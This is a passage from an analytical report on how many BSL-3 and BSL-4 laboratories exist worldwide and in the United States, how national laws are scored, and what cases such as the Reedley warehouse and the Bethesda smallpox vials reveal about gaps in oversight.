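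The 2023 report gives the number of operating BSL-4 laboratories as 51 in most places and 52 in another. Small discrepancies like this suggest a margin of error of at least one or two. They do not affect the report's main findings, but they would matter to anyone using it to establish whether a particular laboratory exists.

### Scorecards for national law

In 2023 the project also scored the laws of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. It used 41 measures, grouped into biosafety (accidental exposures and escapes), biosecurity (theft and deliberate misuse of pathogens) and dual-use research. Dual-use research is peaceful work whose results someone could also use to cause harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible.

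For most measures, a country earns one point if it has a relevant national rule. A national law on dual-use research earns four. The researchers looked for public, binding measures and gave no points for voluntary guidelines, except for one point for self-regulation of dual-use research. The maximum score across the three groups is 48 points.

| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
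|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Gabon | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The project rated 21 of the 27 countries high on biosafety and 12 high on biosecurity. Only Canada rated high on dual-use research, and it was the only country with comprehensive national legislation on the subject. Nine countries scored zero on dual-use research. France scored one point, for a general law protecting whistleblowers.

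These results are not comparable with those of 2021, when Lentzos and Koblentz reported that only about a quarter of countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high on biosafety and biosecurity. They took that figure from a different set of ratings, the Global Health Security Index. They also credited three countries (Australia, Canada and the United States) with national policies on dual-use research, whereas the 2023 figure counts only countries with national legislation, a stricter test. The drop from three countries to one therefore does not mean that two weakened their rules.

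A score based on written law shows that a rule exists but not whether laboratories obey it or anyone enforces it, as King's College London acknowledges. It can also understate safeguards, because it leaves out state or provincial rules and the precautions that laboratories take voluntarily.

It also does not show how many laboratories a rule reaches. The United States earned all 12 points for putting biosafety into practice, which covers areas such as training, inventories and incident reporting. But many of its binding requirements apply only to holders of select agents, and it lost no points for the laboratories those requirements miss. The one biosafety point it lost was for having no national biosafety oversight body, which is close to the gap that GAO had been describing since 2007.

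The researchers ranked the 27 countries on general indexes of governance and stability to judge how well each might enforce its laws. Countries in the upper half for governance had 39 of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories, but only eight of the 18 that were planned or under construction. This is a reasonable cause for concern about the new laboratories, but the evidence is indirect, because a well-governed country may inspect its laboratories poorly and the ranking compares the 27 countries only with one another.

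Tieman and colleagues used the scores in their model, which shows how much can depend on them. They estimated each country's potential for a laboratory leak by adding up the floor space of its BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories and multiplying by a measure of weak regulation. For a country *c*, this is

*r*<sub>c</sub> = *b*<sub>c</sub> × (total floor space in *c*)

Tieman and colleagues give *b*<sub>c</sub> values of 0.77 for India and 0.92 for Gabon, which match the share of the 48 points that each country failed to earn. By the same formula the United States would have 0.125, so a square metre of laboratory in India counts for about six times as much as one in the United States. After 30 days, India was the source of about 30% of the infections in the simulated outbreaks, partly because of its large population. Where the project had no floor-space figure for a laboratory, Tieman and colleagues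 used an average. They present the model as preliminary and warn that the scores omit compliance and enforcement.

### BSL-3+ laboratories

In 2021, colleagues asked the researchers whether the risks really lay in BSL-4 laboratories. Lentzos agreed that these were only part of the problem, and Popular Science quoted her as saying, "BSL-4 labs are the very tip of the iceberg." BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous.

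The 2023 report also covered laboratories that call themselves "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced". These laboratories add precautions to BSL-3 for riskier work, such as filters on the exhaust air, better respirators or a shower on the way out. They most often study highly pathogenic bird flu. Scientists have also used them to reconstruct the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and to make potential pandemic pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. An accident with a pathogen like that could be worse than one with some BSL-4 viruses, because influenza spreads easily.

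The project used the same five steps and found 57 of these laboratories, 55 of them operating. Europe had 21 and North America 19. Universities and government public health bodies had 25 each, four were private, and three belonged to defence organisations. Universities therefore have a larger share of these laboratories than of BSL-4 laboratories.

The count of 57 BSL-3+ laboratories is much less reliable than the BSL-4 count, because no international guidance defines BSL-3+ and the documents that recommend it list different precautions. A laboratory with one extra filter may call itself BSL-3+, while another with every recommended precaution may call itself BSL-3. King's College London also found little or no research showing that the added precautions are adequate for the work.

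Tieman and colleagues were also suspicious of the figure because it was almost the same as the 57 BSL-3 locations that a separate survey of scientific publications had found worldwide. Ordinary BSL-3 laboratories should greatly outnumber enhanced ones. Most of that discrepancy probably comes from the publication survey. Its count of 57 cannot be close to the world total, since GAO had found 1,362 registered BSL-3 laboratories in the United States alone in 2008.

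### Declarations and the lack of an international register

The closest thing to an official international list comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Its members exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, to reassure one another that their work is peaceful. On one form, each country is asked to describe its BSL-4 laboratories, or its BSL-3 laboratories if it has no BSL-4 ones.

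The form has no separate category for BSL-3+ laboratories. A country with a single BSL-4 laboratory can therefore complete it without mentioning any of its BSL-3 or BSL-3+ laboratories, including those that work with enhanced influenza viruses. After a country opens its first BSL-4 laboratory, its form may contain less information about its other laboratories than before.

Many declarations are also missing or private. The treaty had 185 members when King's College London published its report, but only 78 to 92 of them submitted declarations each year from 2017 to 2021, and 35 to 40% of those made them public. Among countries with operating BSL-4 laboratories, 20 submitted declarations and nine published them. The project could not check its own list against the other 11 countries' declarations to see what it had missed.

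King's College London wants WHO to define BSL-3+ and the treaty's members to then add these laboratories to the form. That order makes sense because countries cannot declare a category consistently until they agree on what belongs in it. King's also proposes a longer-term international system to register laboratories doing high-consequence work and oversee their research. WHO could inspect these laboratories, as it already inspects the two remaining stores of smallpox virus, in the United States and Russia, every two years. Alternatively, it could organise visits by teams of experts from different countries.

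WHO's smallpox inspections are a limited precedent because they cover two sites that both governments have agreed to open, whereas the project had found 106 operating BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories. Lentzos said in 2021 that WHO was better suited to this work than the Biological Weapons Convention, but that it had no mandate and would need restructuring. King's College London expects that creating a single powerful body would take a great deal of political capital, with an uncertain outcome.

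*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a recent review, found that there was still no comprehensive international registry of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Even the proposed register would focus on the riskiest work and might leave out most ordinary BSL-3 laboratories. When FAS made its map more than a decade earlier, it left off BSL-3 laboratories because there were "many thousands" of them.

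## Estimates of how many BSL-3 laboratories exist

Estimates for the United States range from 148 to more than 1,600, largely because some researchers counted institutions and others counted individual laboratories. The highest worldwide estimate is 3,515, from 2025. None of the estimates separates laboratories on the federal register from those outside it, so they don't show how many laboratories fall outside all federal programs.

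### Counts from public information

*Biolabs in Your Backyard*, a 2015 USA Today investigation by Alison Young and Nick Penzenstadler, found more than 200 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the United States. Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022), in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, describe this as a count of individual laboratories. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's audits, since 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories had registered with CDC by 2008. The journalists may have missed most of them, but it seems more likely that one entry often covered a whole building or site, because those 1,362 laboratories belonged to only 242 entities.

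In *The global proliferation of high-containment biological laboratories* (2018), Alexandra Peters of Geneva University Hospitals attempted a worldwide count. Peters listed 86 countries that had BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories or were building them. The total was more than 3,204 laboratories, with "well over 1,600" in the United States. Close to 40 of the countries had explicitly described recent construction.

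Eight countries that once had biological weapons programs, including the United States, Russia and China, had at least 2,595 of the laboratories, about 81%. Peters expected this, because a state weapons program needs such laboratories, but did not conclude that the laboratories now do weapons work. The United States had more than 60% of the 2,595, so the total is weak evidence about the other seven countries. Wealth may be a better explanation. All 47 countries that the FTSE stock market index classed as developed, advanced emerging or secondary emerging had at least one high-containment laboratory, although Peters cautions that correlation does not prove causation.

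Peters says the list is certain to be incomplete. Some governments publish a lot about their laboratories and others very little, and Israel does not confirm that it has any. Many high-containment laboratories belong to private or academic institutions, and Peters writes that even the national government often does not know where a laboratory is, who owns it or what it does. A list compiled from public information is likely to miss those laboratories.

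### A search of two million papers

Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, searched the scientific literature for BSL-3 laboratories. Scientists usually describe in a paper where and how they did an experiment, so a laboratory missing from every official list may still appear in its own publications.

The team started with about two million English-language articles published from 2006 to 2021 and held in PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. They used a program to search the full text for variants of "biosafety level 3" and "BSL-3". When an article mentioned BSL-3 containment, the researchers looked for the institution whose laboratory had done the work. They checked each result by reading the article's description of its methods.

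Schuerger and colleagues are highly confident that each institution they identified had a BSL-3 laboratory, but accept that they missed some references to such laboratories even within the archive. Their count is best read as a minimum number of institutions that had a BSL-3 laboratory at some point in those 16 years. Some of the laboratories may since have closed.

One estimate includes 148 institutions in the United States and 69 in China, followed by 18 in India and 17 each in Germany and Spain. The US institutions included federal research centres, universities and companies, while those in China were mainly state laboratories, military hospitals and universities close to the central government.

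The table in the CSET paper adds up to 431 institutions in 57 countries and territories, although the text refers to 58. Russia probably accounts for the difference, because the text reports four Russian institutions but the table omits the country. Adding them brings the total to 435 institutions.

### Laboratories that rarely publish

Many BSL-3 laboratories exist to diagnose disease and have little reason to publish. Schuerger and colleagues give examples in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia, where US aid helped set up laboratories to diagnose and track tuberculosis. They found BSL-3 institutions in 11 African countries. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* refers to 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 of which lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. The two figures come from different years and methods, but one would expect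 a gap this large if most of the region's laboratories are diagnostic.

The CSET search found five institutions in Brazil, where national figures allow a closer check. Vinhas, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, report that the health ministry began planning a network of BSL-3 laboratories in 2002 and delivered 12, with a focus on tuberculosis. More recent data put the national total at 13, including laboratories for agricultural and animal work.

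Vinhas and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may explain the shortfall, because the ministry's laboratories turned to diagnosis and stopped other research. The only BSL-3 laboratory in the state of Bahia did not fully return to research until early 2023. The pandemic can explain only part of the gap, since the search covered 14 years before it. One institution may also run several laboratories, so the five institutions could account for more than five of the 13.

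The count also depends on the search terms. British laboratories usually call BSL-3 "containment level 3", and a paper that uses only that phrase would not match either of CSET's search patterns. This may be why the search found only five institutions in the United Kingdom, fewer than in Belgium or Sweden. The search also excluded papers in languages other than English, though CSET was working on a separate study of institutions that publish in Chinese.

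For the United States, the method's most serious limitation is that it works best on laboratories with federal money. Schuerger and colleagues think they found so many US institutions mainly because federal grants require scientists to publish their results, and often to describe their methods in detail. A university with an NIH grant is therefore likely to appear in the survey, and the NIH Guidelines already cover much of its work. The survey is more likely to miss a company that studies an unlisted pathogen with its own money, because the company has no such duty to publish and may prefer to keep its work from competitors. Federal oversight of such companies is also weakest.

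### The 2025 worldwide count

The largest estimate comes from *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories* by Muluneh, Moa, Lim and MacIntyre (*Journal of Public Health*, 2025). According to the review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, they counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. The review does not explain what they treated as one laboratory or how they found the laboratories.

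Their combined total for the two levels is 3,625 laboratories, only about 420 more than Peters found in 86 countries. Even if the whole increase came from the 63 additional countries they covered, those countries would average fewer than seven laboratories each. A few countries with very large numbers account for most of both totals, so an error in the US figure would matter more than the omission of dozens of smaller countries.

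The BSL-4 figure of 110 gives some reason for caution. Global BioLabs found 69 in 2023, including planned laboratories, and the review cites a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of only 43. About 46% of the 110, or roughly 51, were in WHO's European region, whereas Global BioLabs found 26 in Europe. WHO's region extends into Central Asia, so the two areas don't match exactly, but the difference of 25 would account for more than half of the gap between 69 and 110.

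Global BioLabs seems unlikely to have missed 25 European BSL-4 laboratories, since these buildings are usually expensive and well publicised. Muluneh and colleagues may have counted separate units within a site, or used a looser definition. Eight approved laboratories in the European Union contained at least 20 units in 2013, so counting units rather than laboratories could produce a difference of this size. If BSL-3 units were also counted separately, the 3,515 would include many that share a building.

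### A count of countries mistaken for a count of laboratories

Tieman and colleagues mistook CSET's "locations" for laboratories. They also doubted the Global BioLabs count of BSL-3+ laboratories because it was so close to 57.

The 57 locations in the CSET paper are countries and territories, including the United States, which has 148 institutions. The similarity between 57 and the number of BSL-3+ laboratories is therefore a coincidence. It gives no reason to doubt the BSL-3+ figure or to suppose that the CSET survey found only 57 laboratories. The closest equivalent in the CSET paper is its count of 431 institutions, which is nearly eight times the number of BSL-3+ laboratories, but this still compares institutions with laboratories.

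The mistake did not affect the results of Tieman and colleagues' outbreak model, because they used the comparison only as a check and took the laboratories in the model from Global BioLabs.

Vinhas and colleagues correctly read the 57 as countries, but made a different mistake with the Global BioLabs data. They write that Europe has the most BSL-3 laboratories, with 21, but that is its number of BSL-3+ laboratories. The CSET table lists about 100 European institutions with ordinary BSL-3 laboratories.

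### Comparing the US figures

The table sets the main US estimates beside GAO's figures for registered laboratories. The last US figure is 47.1% of 3,515.

| Source | Unit | Date | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Entities with BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC | 2008 | 242 | |
| GAO | BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC | 2008 | 1,362 | |
| GAO | BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC or the agriculture department | 2008 | 1,643 | |
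| USA Today | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, possibly sites | 2015 | More than 200 | |
| Peters | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories | 2018 | Well over 1,600 | More than 3,204 |
| Schuerger and colleagues | Institutions that published BSL-3 work | 2006–2021 | 148 | 431 |
| Muluneh and colleagues | BSL-3 laboratories | 2025 | About 1,656 | 3,515 |

Most of the difference between 148 and 1,362 arises because the first figure counts institutions and the second counts laboratories. Entities registered with CDC had an average of 5.6 BSL-3 laboratories each in 2008. If CSET's 148 institutions had the same average, they would have about 830 laboratories. The rest of the gap could easily come from institutions that did not publish or whose papers were not in the archive.

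It is unclear what counts as one laboratory. Schuerger and colleagues point out that several laboratories may share one biosafety facility, and that a laboratory can move to another institution. A count may therefore include a shared facility several times, and a researcher working from papers of different dates may count the same group twice if it has moved.

The estimates also differ in date and definition. They span 17 years, during which laboratories opened, closed and changed level. Vinhas and colleagues add that some surveys include laboratories that nobody has officially designated as BSL-3, and that some cover only government laboratories. Some counts also include laboratories that have not yet opened. GAO put the number of US BSL-4 laboratories at 15 in 2007, but at five in the title of a report the following year. Peters found the discrepancy puzzling, though the 15 included some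 laboratories that had not yet opened.

The three highest US figures are close. GAO's total for both departments was 1,643 in 2008, Peters found "well over 1,600" ten years later, and Muluneh and colleagues' percentage implies about 1,656. Either the number of laboratories hardly changed, or the later counts rely partly on the old register figures. Some reliance is plausible because Peters discusses GAO's audits at length. If so, the later estimates would not independently confirm GAO's and would include few unregistered laboratories.

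### Why subtraction does not work

The figure of 1,362 registered laboratories covers only CDC's part of the register. The agriculture department had registered another 281, which accounts for nearly all of the difference of 294 between that figure and the 1,656.

With the later figure of 1,495 registered laboratories, which GAO reported in 2010, the number of unregistered laboratories would instead be 161. If that figure also excluded the agriculture department's laboratories, adding the same 281 would bring the register to 1,776, and the number of unregistered laboratories would be minus 120.

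Better data on dates and departments would not solve the problem, because a survey and a register cover overlapping groups. If *S* is the number of laboratories in a survey and *R* is the number on the register, then

*S* − *R* = (unregistered laboratories that the survey found) − (registered laboratories that it missed)

A difference of 294 could mean that the survey found 294 unregistered laboratories and missed no registered ones, or that it found 700 unregistered laboratories and missed 406 registered ones. Either way, the difference excludes any unregistered laboratories that the survey missed.

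A better method would be to match the two lists by name. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two lists of institutions, the estimate is

estimated total = (institutions on list A × institutions on list B) ÷ institutions on both

In 2024 about 177 registered entities had BSL-3 laboratories, and the CSET survey found 148 institutions with them. CSET's paper does not give the overlap between the two lists, so the overlaps used here are hypothetical. If 100 institutions appeared on both lists, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 262, of which 85 would be unregistered. If only 50 did, the total would be about 524, with 347 unregistered.

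Even with the names, the estimate would be rough. It assumes that being on one list does not affect an institution's chance of being on the other. Large research universities are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the estimate too low. If secrecy around select agent work kept registered laboratories from publishing, that would push the estimate too high. A company that neither registers nor publishes has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the formula would tend to miss the laboratories of most interest to this report.

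### Private laboratories

Part of the uncertainty concerns private companies. About 39 of the 230 entities on the federal register in 2024 were companies, but that figure covers only companies that hold select agents. CSET found some companies among its 148 US institutions, but its paper does not give the number.

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, studied the private sector directly in *Characterizing Private-Sector Research on Human Pathogens in the United States* (2023), with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Gryphon researchers Greene, Cerles and Casagrande also published a journal article on the subject, *Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research* (2024).

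Research on human pathogens includes work at BSL-2, so it is a much broader category than work in BSL-3 laboratories. Estimating the number of private BSL-3 laboratories from the private share of pathogen research would require knowing how much of that research takes place at each level.

A privately owned laboratory may still be under federal oversight, since the company may hold select agents or receive NIH money. To estimate how many private laboratories no federal biosafety program covers, a researcher would need to know each company's funding and pathogens as well as its containment level.

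### Removals from the select agent list

The number of registered laboratories can fall without any laboratory closing. For example, the removal of three *Brucella* species from the list allows some laboratories to leave the register, but no published figure shows how many have done so. The last annual count of registered entities is for 2024, when many were still registered for those species.

The effect on the register may be small, because an entity that holds *Brucella* and another select agent must remain registered for the other agent, and large research institutions often work with several. Inspections fell in 2025, but the lapse in federal funding that autumn could also explain the drop.

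Over a longer period, the register has shrunk by more than a quarter. CDC alone had 242 registered entities with BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, while the joint program had about 177 in 2024. Some laboratories may have closed, and some institutions may have combined their registrations or destroyed their select agents to avoid the cost of compliance. Changes to the select agent list could also have contributed, although the addition of the original SARS virus pushed the number up. Without a count of laboratories outside the register, we can't tell how many of the entities no longer registered still have a working BSL-3 laboratory.

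The Select Agent Program has had the addresses of laboratories that leave its register, so it could ask what became of them. But a laboratory that opens now to study only *Brucella* does not have to contact the program.

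## Laboratories and pathogens discovered by chance

Surveys and registers miss laboratories whose owners publish and file nothing. A few such places have been discovered by chance, because of a garden hose, a lawsuit or the clearing of an old storeroom. Public debate tends to conflate lawful laboratories that nobody counts, dangerous samples forgotten in well-known institutions, and illegal operations. The best-known US case, in Reedley, California, was an illegal operation, but the congressional committee that investigated it also drew conclusions about lawful research.

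### The Reedley warehouse

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in a warehouse wall. The building had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. Harper knocked, and the people inside let her in. She found freezers full of vials, about 1,000 laboratory mice in a foul-smelling storeroom, and three women in white coats and masks packing goods for shipment.

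The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which Congress set up to examine competition with China's Communist Party. The committee obtained thousands of pages of documents by subpoena and interviewed local officials. Those officials were in dispute with CDC, so the committee's account of their phone calls is one-sided. The emails and sworn court filings it quotes are stronger evidence.

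Reedley is a farming town of 26,000 people, and the warehouse stood across the street from houses. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada for contempt of court, ran it under a false name through Universal Meditech and later its successor, Prestige Biotech. The business sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests.

City officials returned with a warrant on 16 March 2023 and found blood, tissue and thousands of vials. Some were labelled in English or Mandarin, some in code and many not at all. Nobody found the full key to the code. The equipment included a biological safety cabinet, a centrifuge, two ultra-low-temperature freezers and 29 other refrigerators and freezers, all running on improvised wiring. By late April some of the refrigerators had failed or were failing. A veterinarian counted 773 living mice and 172 dead ones. A worker said the mice were engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19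 virus.

### The response of federal agencies

After her first visit, Harper reported the site to Fresno County and the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. It remained unclear who should deal with ordinary pathogens in a warehouse.

The city and county then spent weeks asking CDC for help. They told the committee that CDC refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. CDC came only after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. Its staff were on site from 2 to 4 May 2023, about five months after Harper saw the hose.

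CDC staff read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium, hepatitis B and C, dengue virus, SARS-CoV-2 and the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria. None of these is a select agent. CDC thought the tuberculosis and SARS-CoV-2 items were diagnostic specimens rather than cultures, based on their appearance.

CDC did not test anything, including the coded and unlabelled vials. Local officials asked it to test at least a random sample, and offered to pay. In an email that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained, CDC officials replied that they saw no urgent need, because most of what they could identify was neither a select agent nor a serious threat to public health. According to the local officials, CDC gave a different reason in September 2023, saying that the law did not allow it to test samples that nobody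 had labelled as select agents.

The committee found no such law, and noted that CDC had tested unlabelled powder after the anthrax letters of 2001. The two explanations are also hard to reconcile, since urgency would not matter if testing were illegal. CDC's reasoning was circular too. It reported "no evidence of select agents or toxins" based on the labels, then treated the lack of such labels as a reason not to look further. CDC may well have been right about most of the vials, but nobody can check now because contractors acting under a court order destroyed the contents that July, including 448 gallons of medical and biological waste.

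The most alarming detail in the case, a freezer labelled "Ebola", is also the most weakly supported. Local officials and contractors reported finding it, with sealed silver bags inside, while clearing the site in July. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) includes the freezer among CDC's findings, but CDC's own report did not mention it, and its staff did not recall seeing such a label. An official emailed CDC about the freezer on the afternoon of 6 July, but the bags were gone by the time CDC replied the next morning. No photograph was available, and the individual containers did not have "Ebola" written on them. The committee relied on written statements that the label existed. Those statements may be accurate, but the label would still be poor evidence that the freezer held the virus.

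### The laws that the operators broke

Most of the violations had little to do with pathogens. The warehouse broke the city's building code in several ways. The companies threw away dead mice without using a licensed medical waste haulier, had not registered with the state as producers of medical waste, and were not listed as licensed laboratories. They also sold misbranded medical tests.

CDC did not find enough evidence that anyone had broken the rules on select agents or on importing infectious material, partly because there were no shipping records to examine. The committee later said that it had found evidence of imports in documents at the site. Those imports would have been violations if the companies had no permit. CDC planned to send Prestige Biotech two letters, one explaining the import rules and the other what to do if it decided to hold select agents. It also planned to put the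 company on a watch list for import permits.

The House Select Committee on the CCP complained that these letters treated fraudsters as respected scientists. The criticism is fair, but the letters also show how few rules CDC could enforce. CDC had little authority over a store of HIV and tuberculosis samples in a warehouse unless it found a select agent or proof of an illegal import.

Zhu and his associates had bought many of the pathogens from reputable US laboratories. Shoppers must show photo identification to buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which can be made into methamphetamine, but no equivalent federal rule covers the sale of pathogens that are not select agents. The committee wanted similar checks on pathogens and on equipment that could make them more dangerous. Bills introduced in Congress after the discovery would address part of that gap. The committee's argument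 for going beyond select agents has some historical support. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon sickened more than 700 people with salmonella they had bought from a US laboratory.

### The prosecution

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. On 6 May 2026, after a two-week trial, a jury convicted him on all 12 counts: one of conspiracy, eight of wire fraud, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He had sold more than a million faulty COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million. His partner, who faces charges in the same case, left for China shortly before Zhu's arrest.

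None of the counts against Zhu concerned the pathogens. In ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said this still surprised her. The court postponed sentencing from August to October. KMJ reported that the court then moved it to 14 December 2026 and set Zhu's motion for a new trial for 16 November.

The committee found no clear purpose for the pathogens, since the company was reselling imported tests and not making its own. But in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California said that the FDA, CDC and FBI had traced the animals and pathogens to a failed attempt to manufacture COVID-19 tests at the company's earlier site in Fresno. It also said that the animals and pathogens posed no risk to humans.

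The prosecutors' account of the purpose is plausible. Companies that develop a COVID-19 test normally check that it does not react to other infections, and several microbes on CDC's list, such as respiratory syncytial virus and the tuberculosis bacterium, are standard choices for that check. The account explains the malaria sample less well, although Zhu's companies had advertised malaria tests in the early 2010s. The assurance that there was no risk is harder to accept. Nobody had tested the vials, some of the refrigerators had failed, and one worker said that he and his children had fallen ill around the time he was looking after the mice, though no test ever established the cause.

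The trial also showed that an inspection had documented the pathogens at the company's Fresno site about six months before Harper noticed the hose. A court ordered the inspection after a customer sued the company in mid-2022. Inspectors found animals in a space that was not sealed off from the rest of the building, and refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

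A publicly funded employment organisation in Fresno County, which subsidises employers who take on unskilled workers, had also found the company some of its staff. The laboratories that sold it pathogens presumably kept records of the sales. Many people knew the business existed, but none of them was responsible for checking whether it handled pathogens safely.

### What Reedley proves

Reedley was not a working BSL-3 laboratory. It had a safety cabinet but no sign of the controlled airflow and sealed rooms that define that level. If CDC was right that the tuberculosis and SARS-CoV-2 samples were diagnostic specimens, the work might not have needed BSL-3, because laboratories often handle such specimens at BSL-2. Reedley therefore does not add to the number of high-containment laboratories outside the federal register, and it does not show how well lawful private laboratories are run.

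The case shows that a person using a false name could gather pathogens capable of causing serious disease, keep them near a school and homes, and avoid every federal biosafety program. It also shows that federal agencies had no established way to respond when someone alerted them.

The committee went further and concluded that "no one knows whether there are other unknown biolabs in the United States". That is correct, but the Reedley case shows only that there had been at least one. The committee's conclusion follows from the fact that there was no monitoring system, as GAO had established in 2007.

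### The Las Vegas house

In early 2026, authorities found a suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas home and said it was connected to the one in Reedley. ABC30 reported that investigators described "concerning similarities" between the two sites. Fresno County officials assured residents that Reedley was safe. When the jury convicted Zhu that May, his involvement in the Las Vegas site was still unresolved, according to NTD's *Chinese National Tied to Suspected Las Vegas Biolab Found Guilty* (2026).

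Federal agents had arrested Zhu more than two years before the Las Vegas discovery, and Congress had examined his network of companies. If the connection holds and the house was already in use by then, neither investigation led to action on it.

Fresno, Reedley and Las Vegas would be three sites belonging to one operator, so the case is much weaker evidence of how common such places are than three sites with unconnected operators would be. Counting them as separate examples would exaggerate the problem.

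### Select agents in places not registered to hold them

Forgotten samples turn up far more often than illegal laboratories. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. The count includes only finds that the holders reported. Most had mundane causes, such as departed scientists and obsolete labels.

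In the best-known example, from 2014, staff preparing to move an FDA laboratory on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found old vials of smallpox virus in a cold storage room. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. CDC confirmed smallpox DNA in six of them and grew live virus from two. Bethesda is not one of the two authorised stores of the virus. Although the campus was one of the most closely overseen research campuses in the country, its owners and regulators did not know the building contained the vials.

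CDC's proposed definition of a "discovery" covers a registered institution that finds something not listed in its inventory and an unregistered one that finds any select agent. CDC does not say how many of the 100 reports came from institutions already registered for other agents. Judging by the causes it gives, many probably came from established research institutions.

Some finds probably go unreported. Possessing a select agent without registration can bring civil or criminal penalties, so anyone who reports a find is also reporting a possible offence. A scientist who discovers a suspicious vial may be tempted to sterilise it and say nothing. According to Learn Laws, people have so far reported discoveries on a form meant mainly for thefts, losses and releases, which has made the circumstances hard to track.

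CDC has been slow to put its remedy in place. It first proposed the new form and reporting duty in January 2024. The final rule that took effect in January 2025 settled only the list of agents and left the other changes for later, according to FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules. CDC sought comments on the form again from September to November 2026. Its notice still gave the figure of at least 100, although CDC had said in 2024 that reports were continuing to arrive, so the figure is probably out of date as well as incomplete.

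### The horsepox experiment

Lawful work can also go almost unnoticed. In 2016 scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada recreated horsepox, a virus that is related to smallpox and no longer seems to circulate in nature. Tonix, a US drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the research. The team published the work in 2018, and critics argued that it would make smallpox easier to recreate.

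The horsepox project was outside US oversight of dual-use research. The policy at the time covered 15 listed agents and depended on federal funding. Horsepox was neither on that list nor a select agent, and the project was privately funded. The House Select Committee on the CCP, citing GAO, noted that the same gap extends to private work that enhances potential pandemic pathogens that are not select agents.

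If the project had been in the United States, the NIH Guidelines would have required a containment review at a university with NIH funding for such research, but not at a privately funded company. No federal rule would have required anyone at either institution to consider whether the results could be misused.

The scientists consulted Canadian authorities beforehand and described the work to a World Health Organization committee in November 2016. They told the committee that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the work's significance. Canada already had a national law on human pathogens, and Global BioLabs later gave Canada the highest score of any country with a BSL-4 laboratory. A register would have listed the university's laboratory, but the controversy was about the experiment.

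### Which cases a register would reveal

A register works best when laboratory owners are willing to file a form. Most owners of lawful laboratories would be, as long as the form was short and they knew about it.

| Group | Example | How it comes to light now | Would a register reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful laboratory that nobody counts | A company studying an unlisted pathogen with its own money | Through its website or publications, if it has any | Usually |
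| Forgotten material in a known institution | The smallpox vials in Bethesda | When staff move or clear a storeroom | No, because the institution is already known |
| Illegal operation | The Reedley warehouse | Through a complaint, a lawsuit or an unrelated inspection | Not directly, because the operator would not file |

Institutions need inventories to find forgotten samples. They could check a scientist's freezers before the scientist leaves, which would address the main cause CDC describes. A national list of laboratories would not help anyone find an unlabelled box in one of them.

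A register would help against illegal laboratories only if people other than their operators used it. Zhu gave false names to federal investigators and moved towns to escape a lawsuit, so he was unlikely to register voluntarily. But if suppliers could sell pathogens only to registered laboratories, he would have had to register, lie to the supplier or buy elsewhere. Harper could have checked the address against the list on her first day, and running an unlisted laboratory would itself have been an offence. The FBI and CDC would then have had less reason to treat the warehouse as someone else's responsibility.

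### Why chance finds cannot give a rate

The number of cases found depends on how many exist and on how likely each one is to be noticed:

cases found = cases that exist × probability of discovery

If people had noticed and reported half of all misplaced select agents since 2003, 100 reports would imply about 200 cases. If they had reported one in 20, there would be about 2,000. The reports fit either figure equally well, and nobody has measured the probability that a case is noticed and reported. That probability surely differs between settings. A scientist will probably find a dangerous sample in a university freezer eventually, but an inspector might never visit a tidy warehouse with no visible problem, such as a hose through the wall.

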